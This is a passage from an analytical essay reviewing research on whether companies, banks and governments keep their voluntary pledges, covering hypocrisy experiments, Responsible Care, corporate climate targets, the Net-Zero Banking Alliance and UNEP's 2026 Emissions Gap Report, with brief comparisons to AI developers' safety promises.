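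According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 participants in the first experiment read about four possible wrongs: doping in a track team, cheating on a chemistry exam, missing a deadline on a team project, and infidelity. The researchers varied whether the main character or somebody else condemned the behaviour, and whether participants learned how the main character behaved. Condemning the wrong made the character seem more trustworthy and likeable, but only when participants knew nothing about the character's conduct.

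In the second study, condemning a behaviour improved a character's reputation more than directly saying they didn't do it. But participants in the third study thought worse of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of one who did so after simply denying it. If people judge companies the same way, a company that criticises careless competitors may gain more trust than one that describes its own precautions, and lose more if it turns out to be careless.

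The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn a behaviour but admit that they sometimes engage in it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. The honest hypocrites were still inconsistent, so inconsistency alone could not explain the dislike of hypocrites. In the fifth study, admitting to an unrelated but equally serious wrong did not earn characters the same leniency. Jordan and colleagues concluded that people object to the false signal, which only a relevant admission corrects. This conclusion is about the extra penalty for hypocrisy, so a company that discloses a missed target might avoid that penalty and still lose trust for missing the target.

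Admitting in advance that a principle has exceptions seems to work less well. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) studied the stances people take on honesty. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they write that hypocrisy is socially damaging but that "admission to moral nuance" is even worse. The two results are compatible if people forgive someone more readily for breaking a strict standard than for holding a looser one. An institution might therefore leave a condition about its rivals out of a safety promise, because a qualified promise could hurt its reputation more than an unqualified one that it later breaks.

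### Companies whose conduct contradicts their statements

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, gave consumers a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. Participants saw more hypocrisy when the statement came first. An earlier statement works as a promise, while readers can take a later one as a change of course. But the contradiction made the company seem more hypocritical in either order, so a company that responds to bad news by announcing its values may make matters worse.

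The result gives companies a reason to say little until someone criticises them, much as Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash does. The experimental result doesn't show that companies that make early statements behave worse.

Consumers also see hypocrisy where nobody has deceived them. *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, by Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, describes how both deceptive practices and inconsistent behaviour can create this perception. *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* reports six experiments on a similar distinction. In "motive-based" hypocrisy, a company's actions suggest an ulterior motive, as when it pledges to address climate change but lobbies against environmental regulation. In "results-based" hypocrisy, it falls short of a goal or gets inconsistent results. Participants saw hypocrisy in both cases, and this perception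 led to harsh social media posts and moral condemnation.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that false signals explain all of the dislike. Perhaps participants treat a missed target as evidence that the company never meant to reach it. Sincere companies miss targets too, so an evaluator can't treat widespread public accusations as proof of deceit.

### Advisers who do not follow their own advice

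Climate researchers who fly to conferences and tell audiences to fly less are easily accused of hypocrisy. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016), in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility*, measured how much this affects credibility in two large online surveys. Participants imagined attending a talk by a leading climate researcher and then read one of 18 variations of the scenario, as Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* describes. On a scale from −1 to +1, the speaker's credibility averaged 0.55 when a question from the audience revealed low energy use at home and 0.00 when it revealed high energy use.

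Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, repeated the test with 3,646 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. This time the speaker also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Credibility averaged 0.51 for the speaker with low home energy use and 0.07 for the one with high use.

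The scale overstates the loss of trust. One of its six items was about whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with the advice, which is what differed between versions of the story. That item could account for up to 0.33 of the 0.44-point difference. Some of the effect must have come from the other items, which covered the speaker's sincerity and the quality of the advice, among other things.

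Support for the speaker's policy changed much less. On a five-point scale, it was about 0.2 points lower when the speaker used a lot of energy, and only 0.07 points lower for renewable energy, which could be chance. The researchers also report that 32% of participants who found the speaker least credible intended to save energy at home, compared with 92% of those who found him most credible. This comparison cannot show that credibility caused the difference, because people who already care about the climate are likely both to trust a climate researcher and to save energy.

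The speaker with the high energy bill admitted it as soon as he was asked, and his credibility still suffered. This differs from the finding on honest hypocrites, possibly because he admitted it only after giving his advice, or because Attari and colleagues compared him with someone who followed the advice rather than with someone who did no better and kept quiet.

Changing his behaviour helped much more. In a separate survey of 1,772 people, some participants read that the researcher had once flown all over the world or used far more energy at home than average, but had since cut back partly or completely. Whether the change was partial or complete, participants found him about as credible as a researcher with a low footprint. For home energy, the partial change meant using efficient light bulbs and adjusting the thermostat to save energy, while the complete one included solar panels and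 a smaller house. If the public judges companies the same way, a modest and visible improvement could restore most of the trust a company has lost, even if much of the original problem remains.

### Governments that back down

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the domestic political penalty that leaders face when they make a threat abroad and then back down. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) tested for these costs in public opinion surveys. Americans read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another he threatened to intervene and then did not. Participants approved less of the president who had made the empty threat, although neither president used force. The penalty increased with the level of escalation.

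The president stayed out in both versions, so disagreement over whether to fight cannot explain the difference. Some participants may still have objected to the threat itself rather than to the retreat.

A leader who has made a threat has to weigh the embarrassment of backing down against the unpopularity of war. Trager and Vavreck (2011) noted in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the two, leaving open whether audience costs make threats more believable. They therefore measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco write in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that how much real leaders suffer for backing down is also still disputed.

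Governments that make climate pledges face a similar choice between an unpopular breach and an expensive policy. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked Americans to imagine that their government had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged a 25% cut in carbon dioxide emissions. In the first of four experiments, 2,884 participants read that the government then passed no new laws, laws that cut emissions by 5%, or laws that cut them by 25%. The laws also raised energy prices by 4% or 10%. Half of the participants also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

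| What the government did after its pledge | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that delivered a fifth of its promise would have been only 9 percentage points less popular than one that delivered all of it. If other countries criticised the government only when it fell short, the gap would have been about 30 points. Criticism had little effect when the government had done nothing, since most people already disapproved.

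Criticism reduced approval of the 5% cut more among Democrats (24 points) than among Republicans (15 points). In a January 2021 experiment with 2,878 participants, criticism lowered approval by between 13 and 19 points, with no clear difference between criticism from allies, from other countries and from both together.

Tingley and Tomz also tested how a government could reply to criticism. After a 5% cut, criticism lowered its approval by 22 points if it did not reply, 16 points if it told other countries not to meddle, and 8 points if it apologised, agreed with its critics and said it would do more in future. But the apology involved no action, only a new promise from a government that had just broken one. The experiment did not test what happened afterwards, and Tingley and Tomz caution that the public might stop accepting apologies if no further cuts followed.

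*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin, 2012) examined whether audiences care more about consistency between words and deeds or about the policy itself. The Paris experiment cannot fully separate the two. Every participant read about the same pledge, so the government that kept its word also did the most for the climate, and some people may have approved of it for that reason alone. To isolate the effect of the broken promise, researchers would need to compare reactions to the same 5% cut by a government that had promised 25% and by one that had promised nothing.

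A pledge by itself may change what people want. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports survey experiments in which support for emissions policies was much higher when the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the agreement's targets are voluntary. This fits the argument, at least for public opinion, that talk can help bring about action.

### Moral licensing

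A promise might also affect the person who makes it. Moral licensing is the claim that people who have done something good, or merely described themselves as good, then feel free to act worse. If it applied to institutions, publishing a safety policy could make staff less careful. It would also suggest a psychological reason for Brunsson's suggestion that talking in one direction makes it easier to act in the opposite one.

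Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) asked people to write a short story about themselves using either flattering or unflattering words, then invited them to donate to charity. Those who had used the flattering words gave less. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2014) reported three failed attempts to replicate results from that research.

The same three researchers combined 91 studies of moral licensing, with 7,397 participants, in a 2015 meta-analysis. The average effect was fairly small, at 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that studies finding no effect were less likely to be published. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this bias, one method reduced the average to 0.18 and another to roughly zero. The effect may therefore be very small or may not exist. Most of the evidence also comes from individuals making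 minor choices, which are very different from a company's decision about whether to fund a safety team.

Findings on related questions are no better established. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed 2024 attempt to reproduce an influential study of how group membership affects moral judgement. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* describes 61 people who could earn money by giving electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy someone else would be for choosing the shocks. Many blamed others for choices like their own, and those who did this more showed less motivation to help other people. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues found in *Being good to look good* that among people who wanted a good reputation, those who described themselves as more moral were harsher on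 others than on themselves.

These correlations do not show that virtuous statements cause bad conduct. People who care little about others may have more need to look good. Similarly, a company may publish a pledge because it already plans to cut corners, in which case withdrawing the pledge would not make it more careful.

### From opinions to conduct

The experiments measure people's reactions, and even a strong reaction can be mistaken. A researcher's electricity bill changed people's support for a carbon tax, although it has no bearing on whether the tax would reduce emissions. People may also look for hypocrisy when they want a reason to reject a message. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people are most likely to point out someone's inconsistencies when that person's message or behaviour threatens them. If so, the number of accusations an institution attracts partly reflects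 how unwelcome its message is.

None of these stories could show whether disapproval changes what an institution does. Attari and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how policy support in a survey translates into political action, and cite research by Levine and Kline (2017) in which legislators responded far more to organised activists than to public opinion. They also did not test whether the loss of credibility lasts. Their participants were young and mostly well educated. About 40% called themselves liberal or extremely liberal, and 14% called themselves conservative or extremely conservative.

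Participants also knew more than the public usually does. Tingley and Tomz told them exactly what the government had pledged and what it had done, and based the main results on people who answered at least 80% of the comprehension questions correctly. Outside a survey, somebody has to discover a breach and publicise it, which is why Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press. Missed corporate targets rarely get much attention.

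None of these experiments involved an AI company. An AI developer may break a safety promise by running a dangerous-capability test late or interpreting a threshold loosely, and few customers could recognise either as a breach. The Paris results suggest customers might give the company most of the credit for a partly kept promise until a critic explained what was missing.

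## Statistical studies of companies' environmental pledges

Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of many toxic chemicals to the government. Researchers have used these reports and similar records to compare environmental pledges with the conduct of thousands of companies. The records often show whether a company kept a promise, but whether the promise changed the company's conduct is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it.

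### Comparing firms that pledge with firms that do not

A voluntary programme is a scheme that firms choose to join, accepting standards stricter than the law requires. Suppose a group of paint manufacturers joins one, and over five years their average solvent discharge falls from 100 tonnes to 80. Meanwhile, the average for similar manufacturers outside the programme falls from 90 tonnes to 75, perhaps because filters have become cheaper. If the members would have cut 15 tonnes anyway, the programme caused only 5 tonnes of their 20-tonne cut. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

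The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. But firms choose whether to join, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that affect their later emissions, a problem known as selection bias. A manufacturer that has already ordered new filters can join at no extra cost, and the calculation wrongly credits the programme with the filters' effect. Another with old, leaky plants may join for advice or a better image, and its slow progress makes the programme look less effective. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that nobody knows in advance which bias will be larger.

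The simplest correction is to compare firms of similar size in the same line of business, but this accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. A fixed-effects model compares each firm with itself at different times, which removes the effect of any difference between firms that stays constant, such as a badly designed site. The estimate of a programme's effect then comes only from firms that join or leave during the study, and there may be few of them.

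An instrumental variable is something that makes a firm more likely to join a programme but has no other effect on the emissions being studied. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey may persuade the company to join, and the programme then also covers its plant in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant is in the programme for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, so researchers can compare it more fairly with plants outside. The method fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana.

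### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to regain the public's trust by itself.

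The chemical industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The American codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less office paper.

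One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. The firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known. They also polluted more than comparable firms, possibly because heavier polluters had the most to gain from the programme's advice or reputation.

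Membership did not seem to speed up members' emissions cuts. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members reduced their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction while falling behind other companies.

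When King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model to compare members' progress with that of other firms, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance, so they advised caution about concluding that the programme did harm. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that few plants changed status during the study, and that the production figures behind some of its estimates were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report its production ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

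Their own study used instrumental variables. In their working paper, members' air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year during the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members, but members' advantage disappeared once they allowed for the differences between the two groups. In the version they published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so this increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

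The working paper had found increases of only 7 to 9%, and only in some versions of the analysis, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Neither study found that members cut pollution faster because of the programme. King and Lenox suggest that if outsiders cannot tell members apart, a firm can use the programme as a "smoke screen" and, once the pressure on it eases, may put less effort into controlling its pollution.

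### Accidents and outside auditors

The same programme may have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% of the same baseline. Both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents, but they differ too much to show by how much.

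Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, suggest that following safety rules is in a plant's own interest. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and stops production, whereas the neighbours bear much of the harm from routine pollution. A promise to prevent accidents may therefore be easier to keep than a promise to cut routine pollution. The safety benefit of membership may not have lasted, since Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. The rest of the industry may have caught up by then.

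Li and colleagues also describe how activists tested the programme's openness. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 members' plants and asked nine questions about policies that members had agreed to make public. Of the plants called, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the activists repeated the calls two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

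By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Also in 2002, the association decided to require independent audits. When the Duke Chronicle (2002) reported on King and Lenox's research, the programme's defenders cited its new management system and outside verification. From 2005, auditors had to certify each member's management system and renew the certificate every three years. They checked that a company had procedures for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the programme still did not require plants to meet any particular emissions level.

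The association's *Responsible Care Overview* cites these audits as a reason to trust the programme, but researchers have not found that the audits changed members' conduct. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. The studies could have missed a modest improvement, especially in accidents, which are rare. The results still fit means-ends decoupling, because a company can pass an audit of its procedures every three years without reducing its emissions.

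### Early joiners, late joiners and the Global Compact

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied Climate Challenge, a programme in which American electric utilities agreed with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions in the second half of the 1990s. Overall, members did not cut emissions significantly more than non-members, but early joiners made larger cuts than late joiners. The early joiners were also under more political pressure from their state governments. The late joiners could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing less to reduce their emissions.

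An evaluator might therefore give more credit to companies that sign first. But the pattern isn't universal. King and Lenox found little evidence that firms joining Responsible Care after 1990 differed from the original members.

Companies that sign the United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, endorse principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and they report on their own progress. The Compact can remove a company that fails to report, but it does not verify the reports. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed almost 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010. Members performed worse than non-members on costly, fundamental aspects of conduct and better only on superficial ones. An evaluator who counted policies and public statements could easily have concluded that members performed better overall.

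### What became of the targets for 2020

Studies of voluntary programmes measure whether joining changed a company's conduct. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines the simpler question of whether companies met their own targets. The study includes 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and reported those targets to CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate disclosures. The targets covered most of the emissions from a firm's own operations or from the energy it bought, and the average promised cut was 24%.

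| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it before the final result | 320 | 30.7% |

In 2017 the airline Finnair promised to reduce the carbon intensity of its operations by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Its financial statements for 2020 did not mention that target but contained two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

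Some firms drop a target because they have adopted a stricter one, and the firms whose targets disappeared had cut emissions about as much as those that met theirs. But many were avoiding admitting failure. Among the firms whose targets disappeared, Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result for those that had promised an absolute reduction, and 63% of them would have missed their targets. If the same proportion held for all 320 firms whose targets disappeared, about 28% of the whole sample would have failed, compared with the 8.5% that reported failing.

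The true number of dropped targets may be higher still, because the study left out firms that stopped reporting to CDP altogether and counted a firm as successful if it met one target and quietly dropped another. The figure for targets met relies on firms' own reports, and without a comparison group the study cannot show how many firms would have made the same cuts without a target. Counting only admitted failures would make the energy industry look like one of the most reliable in the sample, since only two of its firms reported a failure, but about 39% stopped reporting on their targets.

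The failures drew little attention. Of the 88 firms that missed their targets, the researchers found press coverage of the failure for only three: FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. All three had acknowledged missing the target in their sustainability reports. Only a third of the failing firms whose reports the researchers could find had done so. None of the 320 disappearances attracted coverage. Neither share prices nor rating agencies' environmental scores changed significantly after the failures, although firms' scores and press coverage had improved when they announced the targets.

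A firm could thus gain from making a promise and lose nothing measurable by breaking it. Theory predicts that under these conditions insincere firms will make promises too. The experiments on Paris pledges suggest that the public would have disapproved if it had known about the failures. But when failures by FedEx and Kraft Heinz made headlines, their shares returned 4.2% and 5.8% less than expected over roughly the next two weeks. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but only firms that admitted failure risked this penalty. An evaluator who wants to encourage disclosure should treat a dropped target at least as severely as an acknowledged miss.

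A larger share of companies' targets disappeared in countries that required environmental disclosures or put a price on carbon, perhaps because publicly missing a target had worse consequences there. A smaller share disappeared in countries with a freer press.

Researchers have also tried to identify weak pledges before they fall due by looking for signs such as heavy reliance on carbon offsets. BusinessThink's *Walking the net zero talk* reports 2026 research that found such signs at 96% of pledging companies, too many to separate sincere pledges from insincere ones. The signs were only weakly correlated, so a company could easily show one but not another.

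### BP's production target

BP publicly weakened a target long before it was due. In August 2020, the oil company said it would produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019, when it produced about 2.6 million barrels a day. (The figures count gas as its equivalent in oil and exclude BP's share of the Russian producer Rosneft.) In February 2023, BP reduced the planned cut to 25%. Two years later, it abandoned the target and planned to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. It also reduced its planned spending on low-carbon businesses by more than $5 billion a year.

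BP's promise to cut production had become more expensive to keep. When BP made it in 2020, the pandemic had depressed oil prices, so producing less would have meant giving up relatively little profit. Prices rose sharply in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and some shareholders pressed the company for higher returns. BP can reasonably call its change of plan a response to new facts, but large swings in the oil price are normal, and an outsider could have asked in 2020 whether BP would still want to produce less after the next rise.

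BP's reversals do not show whether its managers meant what they said in 2020, or how often such promises fail, since BP is only one prominent company. An evaluator in 2030 who does not have the 2020 target may find that BP did exactly what it said.

### Banks' net-zero commitments

Banks have few emissions of their own, so their climate pledges mainly concern the companies they finance. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, formed in 2021 with United Nations support, promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. They also had to set 2030 targets for high-emitting sectors of their choice and have an outside body validate those targets within four years. The alliance grew to more than 138 banks with over 40% of the world's banking assets.

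*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tested the effect of these commitments using the European Central Bank's records of loans to companies. Thirty-four of the 331 banking groups in the data had joined. Members averaged about €446 billion in assets, compared with about €30 billion for the rest, and lent a larger share of their money to mining, a category that includes coal, oil and gas.

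Total lending to a polluting industry also depends on how much its companies want to borrow. The researchers therefore measured how each member bank's lending to the sectors it had targeted changed relative to its other lending, and compared this with the same difference at banks outside the alliance. When a company borrowed from both a member and a non-member, they could also compare the two banks' loans to that company, which removed most differences in demand.

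The members did not withdraw from the sectors they had targeted any faster than other banks. The Japan Times (2024) reported that they had cut lending to those sectors by 20%, but so had banks that made no commitment. The estimates in *Business as Usual* were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 2.6%, so they are much stronger evidence of little or no effect than an insignificant result from a small or noisy sample would be.

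Sastry and colleagues also found no sign that members were getting polluting companies to change, although some banks argue that they can do more by staying with such companies and pressing them. Members' borrowers were no more likely than other companies to set emissions targets, and the borrowers' verified emissions did not fall significantly. Members also did not increase their funding of renewable power projects any faster than other banks. Members' own environmental ratings did improve after they joined, by an average of 0.77 points on a ten-point scale.

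The study covers only the first few years of a promise that runs to 2050, and ten of the 34 members had not yet set any sector targets. If the alliance had persuaded other banks to change their lending too, the comparison would have missed that effect. Studies of other lenders have had mixed results, and some have found banks withdrawing from coal mining.

Republican politicians in the United States soon accused the alliance's banks of colluding against fossil fuel companies. By the end of 2024, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citibank and Bank of America had announced that they were leaving, according to Trellis. The remaining members voted in 2025 to loosen their rules on alignment with the Paris Agreement, Sustainable Investor reported. More banks left, and the alliance suspended its activities on 27 August 2025 and closed that October. In *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, Levy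 and Kaplan (2025) attribute the retreat more to business reasons than to politics, arguing that such alliances had never made much commercial sense.

Trellis noted that all the banks that left the alliance, except Wells Fargo, appeared to still have net-zero pledges of their own. A bank's departure is also weak evidence that its lending will change, since membership had made no measurable difference to lending in Europe. However, the remaining pledges may have little substance. Transition Pathway Initiative's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* describes a review of 36 large banks, which on average met only 18% of 77 criteria. Most of the banks that had updated their policies had weakened their disclosures in some areas.

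### Programmes with audits and sanctions

Some voluntary programmes seem to have improved conduct. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. A government regulator backed the institute. Twice the institute passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so no operator risked losing much business by spending more on safety.

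Companies that obtain a certificate from Mexico's Clean Industry Program can delay inspections and possible fines (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification* found that patterns of compliance fit a model in which certification helps regulators concentrate on other firms. Both features make certification more valuable to clean companies, but this evidence does not measure how much pollution the programme prevented.

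ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems, relies on outside auditors rather than a regulator. In reviewing the research, Vidovic and colleagues (2013) single out two studies, by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), that found larger pollution reductions at certified plants than at others. A third study found no link between certification and lower emissions. The favourable results are puzzling because the chemical industry modelled the certification for its own programme, Responsible Care, on ISO 14001 and seems to have gained nothing from it. The difference may arise because plants seek ISO certification when they expect to benefit from it, whereas Responsible Care imposed audits on all its existing members.

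The estimated effect of a programme can also depend on the comparison used. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, launched in 1991, asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals but did not penalise those that failed. An early study credited it with significant reductions. Innes and Sam (2008) note in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* that Vidovic and Khanna later argued that the effect vanished after they allowed for changes that would have happened anyway.

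| Programme | Who checks members | What a member risks by failing | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Members themselves, later other companies | Expulsion, which the association never used | No benefit for pollution; probably fewer accidents at first |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors of management systems | Loss of certification | No detectable change from the audits |
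| UN Global Compact | Nobody verifies the reports | Removal for not reporting | Worse conduct on costly measures |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Members themselves, with outside validation of targets | Removal for not reporting | No measurable effect on European lending |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors of management systems | Loss of certification | Lower pollution in the two strongest studies, but not in all |
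| Nuclear operators' institute | Industry inspectors and a government regulator | A regulator's inspection or shutdown order | Lower accident risk, according to Rees |

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King argues that successful programmes need outside pressure, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for changing the rules. The record suggests that having an audit matters less than what the audit measures and what happens to a company that fails it. Auditors who examine only procedures can certify a plant that pollutes as much as before. A regulator that can close the plant gives its owner a reason to fix the problem. But this conclusion rests on a handful of programmes that also differ in other ways and were not assigned their rules at random.

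King and Lenox suggest that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", who don't share the industry's interests but can find out what its members do. King and Lenox could make their own assessment only because American chemical plants have to report emissions every year, and they doubted that anyone could repeat it in many other industries. No comparable public record exists for the safety practices of AI developers.

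## Measuring countries' climate pledges against their policies and emissions

Outsiders can estimate a country's greenhouse gas emissions more easily than a company's, because the fuel an economy burns shows up in production and trade statistics. Every year since 2010, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has used such estimates to compare governments' climate pledges with their policies and with agreed temperature goals. It published its seventeenth Emissions Gap Report, *The point of return*, on 21 October 2026.

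### How the Emissions Gap Report works

The report begins with an inventory of past emissions. UNEP converts emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause about the same warming, then adds them up. The total for 2025 was 58.4 billion tonnes, according to the report's summary, which is reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

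Modelling groups then make two projections. The first, for current policies, includes only the laws and programmes that governments have already adopted. The second assumes that governments deliver their nationally determined contributions (NDCs) in full. It gives a range because some pledges are conditional.

In the last step, modellers start from a temperature goal and work out a pathway, a schedule of how fast emissions would have to fall to meet it.

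The implementation gap is emissions under current policies minus emissions under the NDCs. The ambition gap, which UNEP calls the emissions gap, is emissions under the NDCs minus emissions on the pathway.

Analysts also use climate models to convert each projection into a temperature, which requires assuming what happens in the decades after the pledges end. UNEP projects warming this century of 2.6°C if governments deliver their NDCs and continue with similar efforts, and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026).

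### The size of the two gaps

The 2026 report uses two main pathways. The "lowest overshoot" pathway has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about an even chance of bringing it back to 1.5°C by 2100. The other has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C. UNEP states the required cuts as percentages of 2025 emissions, which were 58.4 billion tonnes.

| | Cut by 2030 | Emissions in 2030 (billion tonnes) | Cut by 2035 | Emissions in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
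|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delivery of NDCs | 5–8% | 53.7–55.5 | 11–15% | 49.6–52.0 |
| Below-2°C pathway | 11% | 52.0 | 24% | 44.4 |
| Lowest-overshoot 1.5°C pathway | 18% | 47.9 | 45% | 32.1 |

The ambition gap for 2035 is therefore between 17.5 billion tonnes (49.6 minus 32.1) and 19.9 billion (52.0 minus 32.1). If governments kept every promise, they would make between a quarter and a third of the cuts that the 1.5°C pathway requires. UNEP puts the smaller gap at 16 billion tonnes. Rounding explains part of the difference, and the rest is probably because the pathway models start from slightly different emissions than the inventory.

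The implementation gap, the difference between emissions under current policies and emissions under countries' pledges, is smaller. In 2025, UNEP found that G20 members' new 2035 pledges would reduce emissions by only 2.8 billion tonnes compared with current policies, the Mail & Guardian reported. *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott, 2026) cites a UNEP estimate that the global gap is slightly less than the annual emissions of the United States, which are about 6 billion tonnes.

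The ambition gap for 2035 is much larger than the other gap by either estimate. The temperature projections show the same pattern. Delivering the pledges would lower projected warming by 0.2°C, while the difference between 2.6°C and the peak of the lowest-overshoot pathway is 0.8 to 0.9°C.

The two gaps are closer in size for 2030, when the ambition gap is 5.8 to 7.6 billion tonnes, not much more than the global implementation gap that Elliott cites. A government that wants to reduce emissions soon may achieve nearly as much by carrying out its existing pledge as by announcing a stronger one.

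### Why a gap can shrink without progress

UNEP's 2025 report used a 1.5°C pathway on which emissions started falling in 2020. Emissions did not fall, and by 2026 no plausible cut could limit warming to 1.6°C. UNEP replaced the pathway with one that starts in 2025 and allows higher peak warming. Against the old pathway, the 2035 emissions gap would have been 25 billion tonnes instead of 16 billion.

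Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the report, warned that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress, because the benchmark has worsened. A reader who compared only the headline figures from 2025 and 2026 would think governments were closing the gap, when they had made it impossible to close. UNEP had good reason to update the pathway and published the comparison with the old one, so readers can correct for the change.

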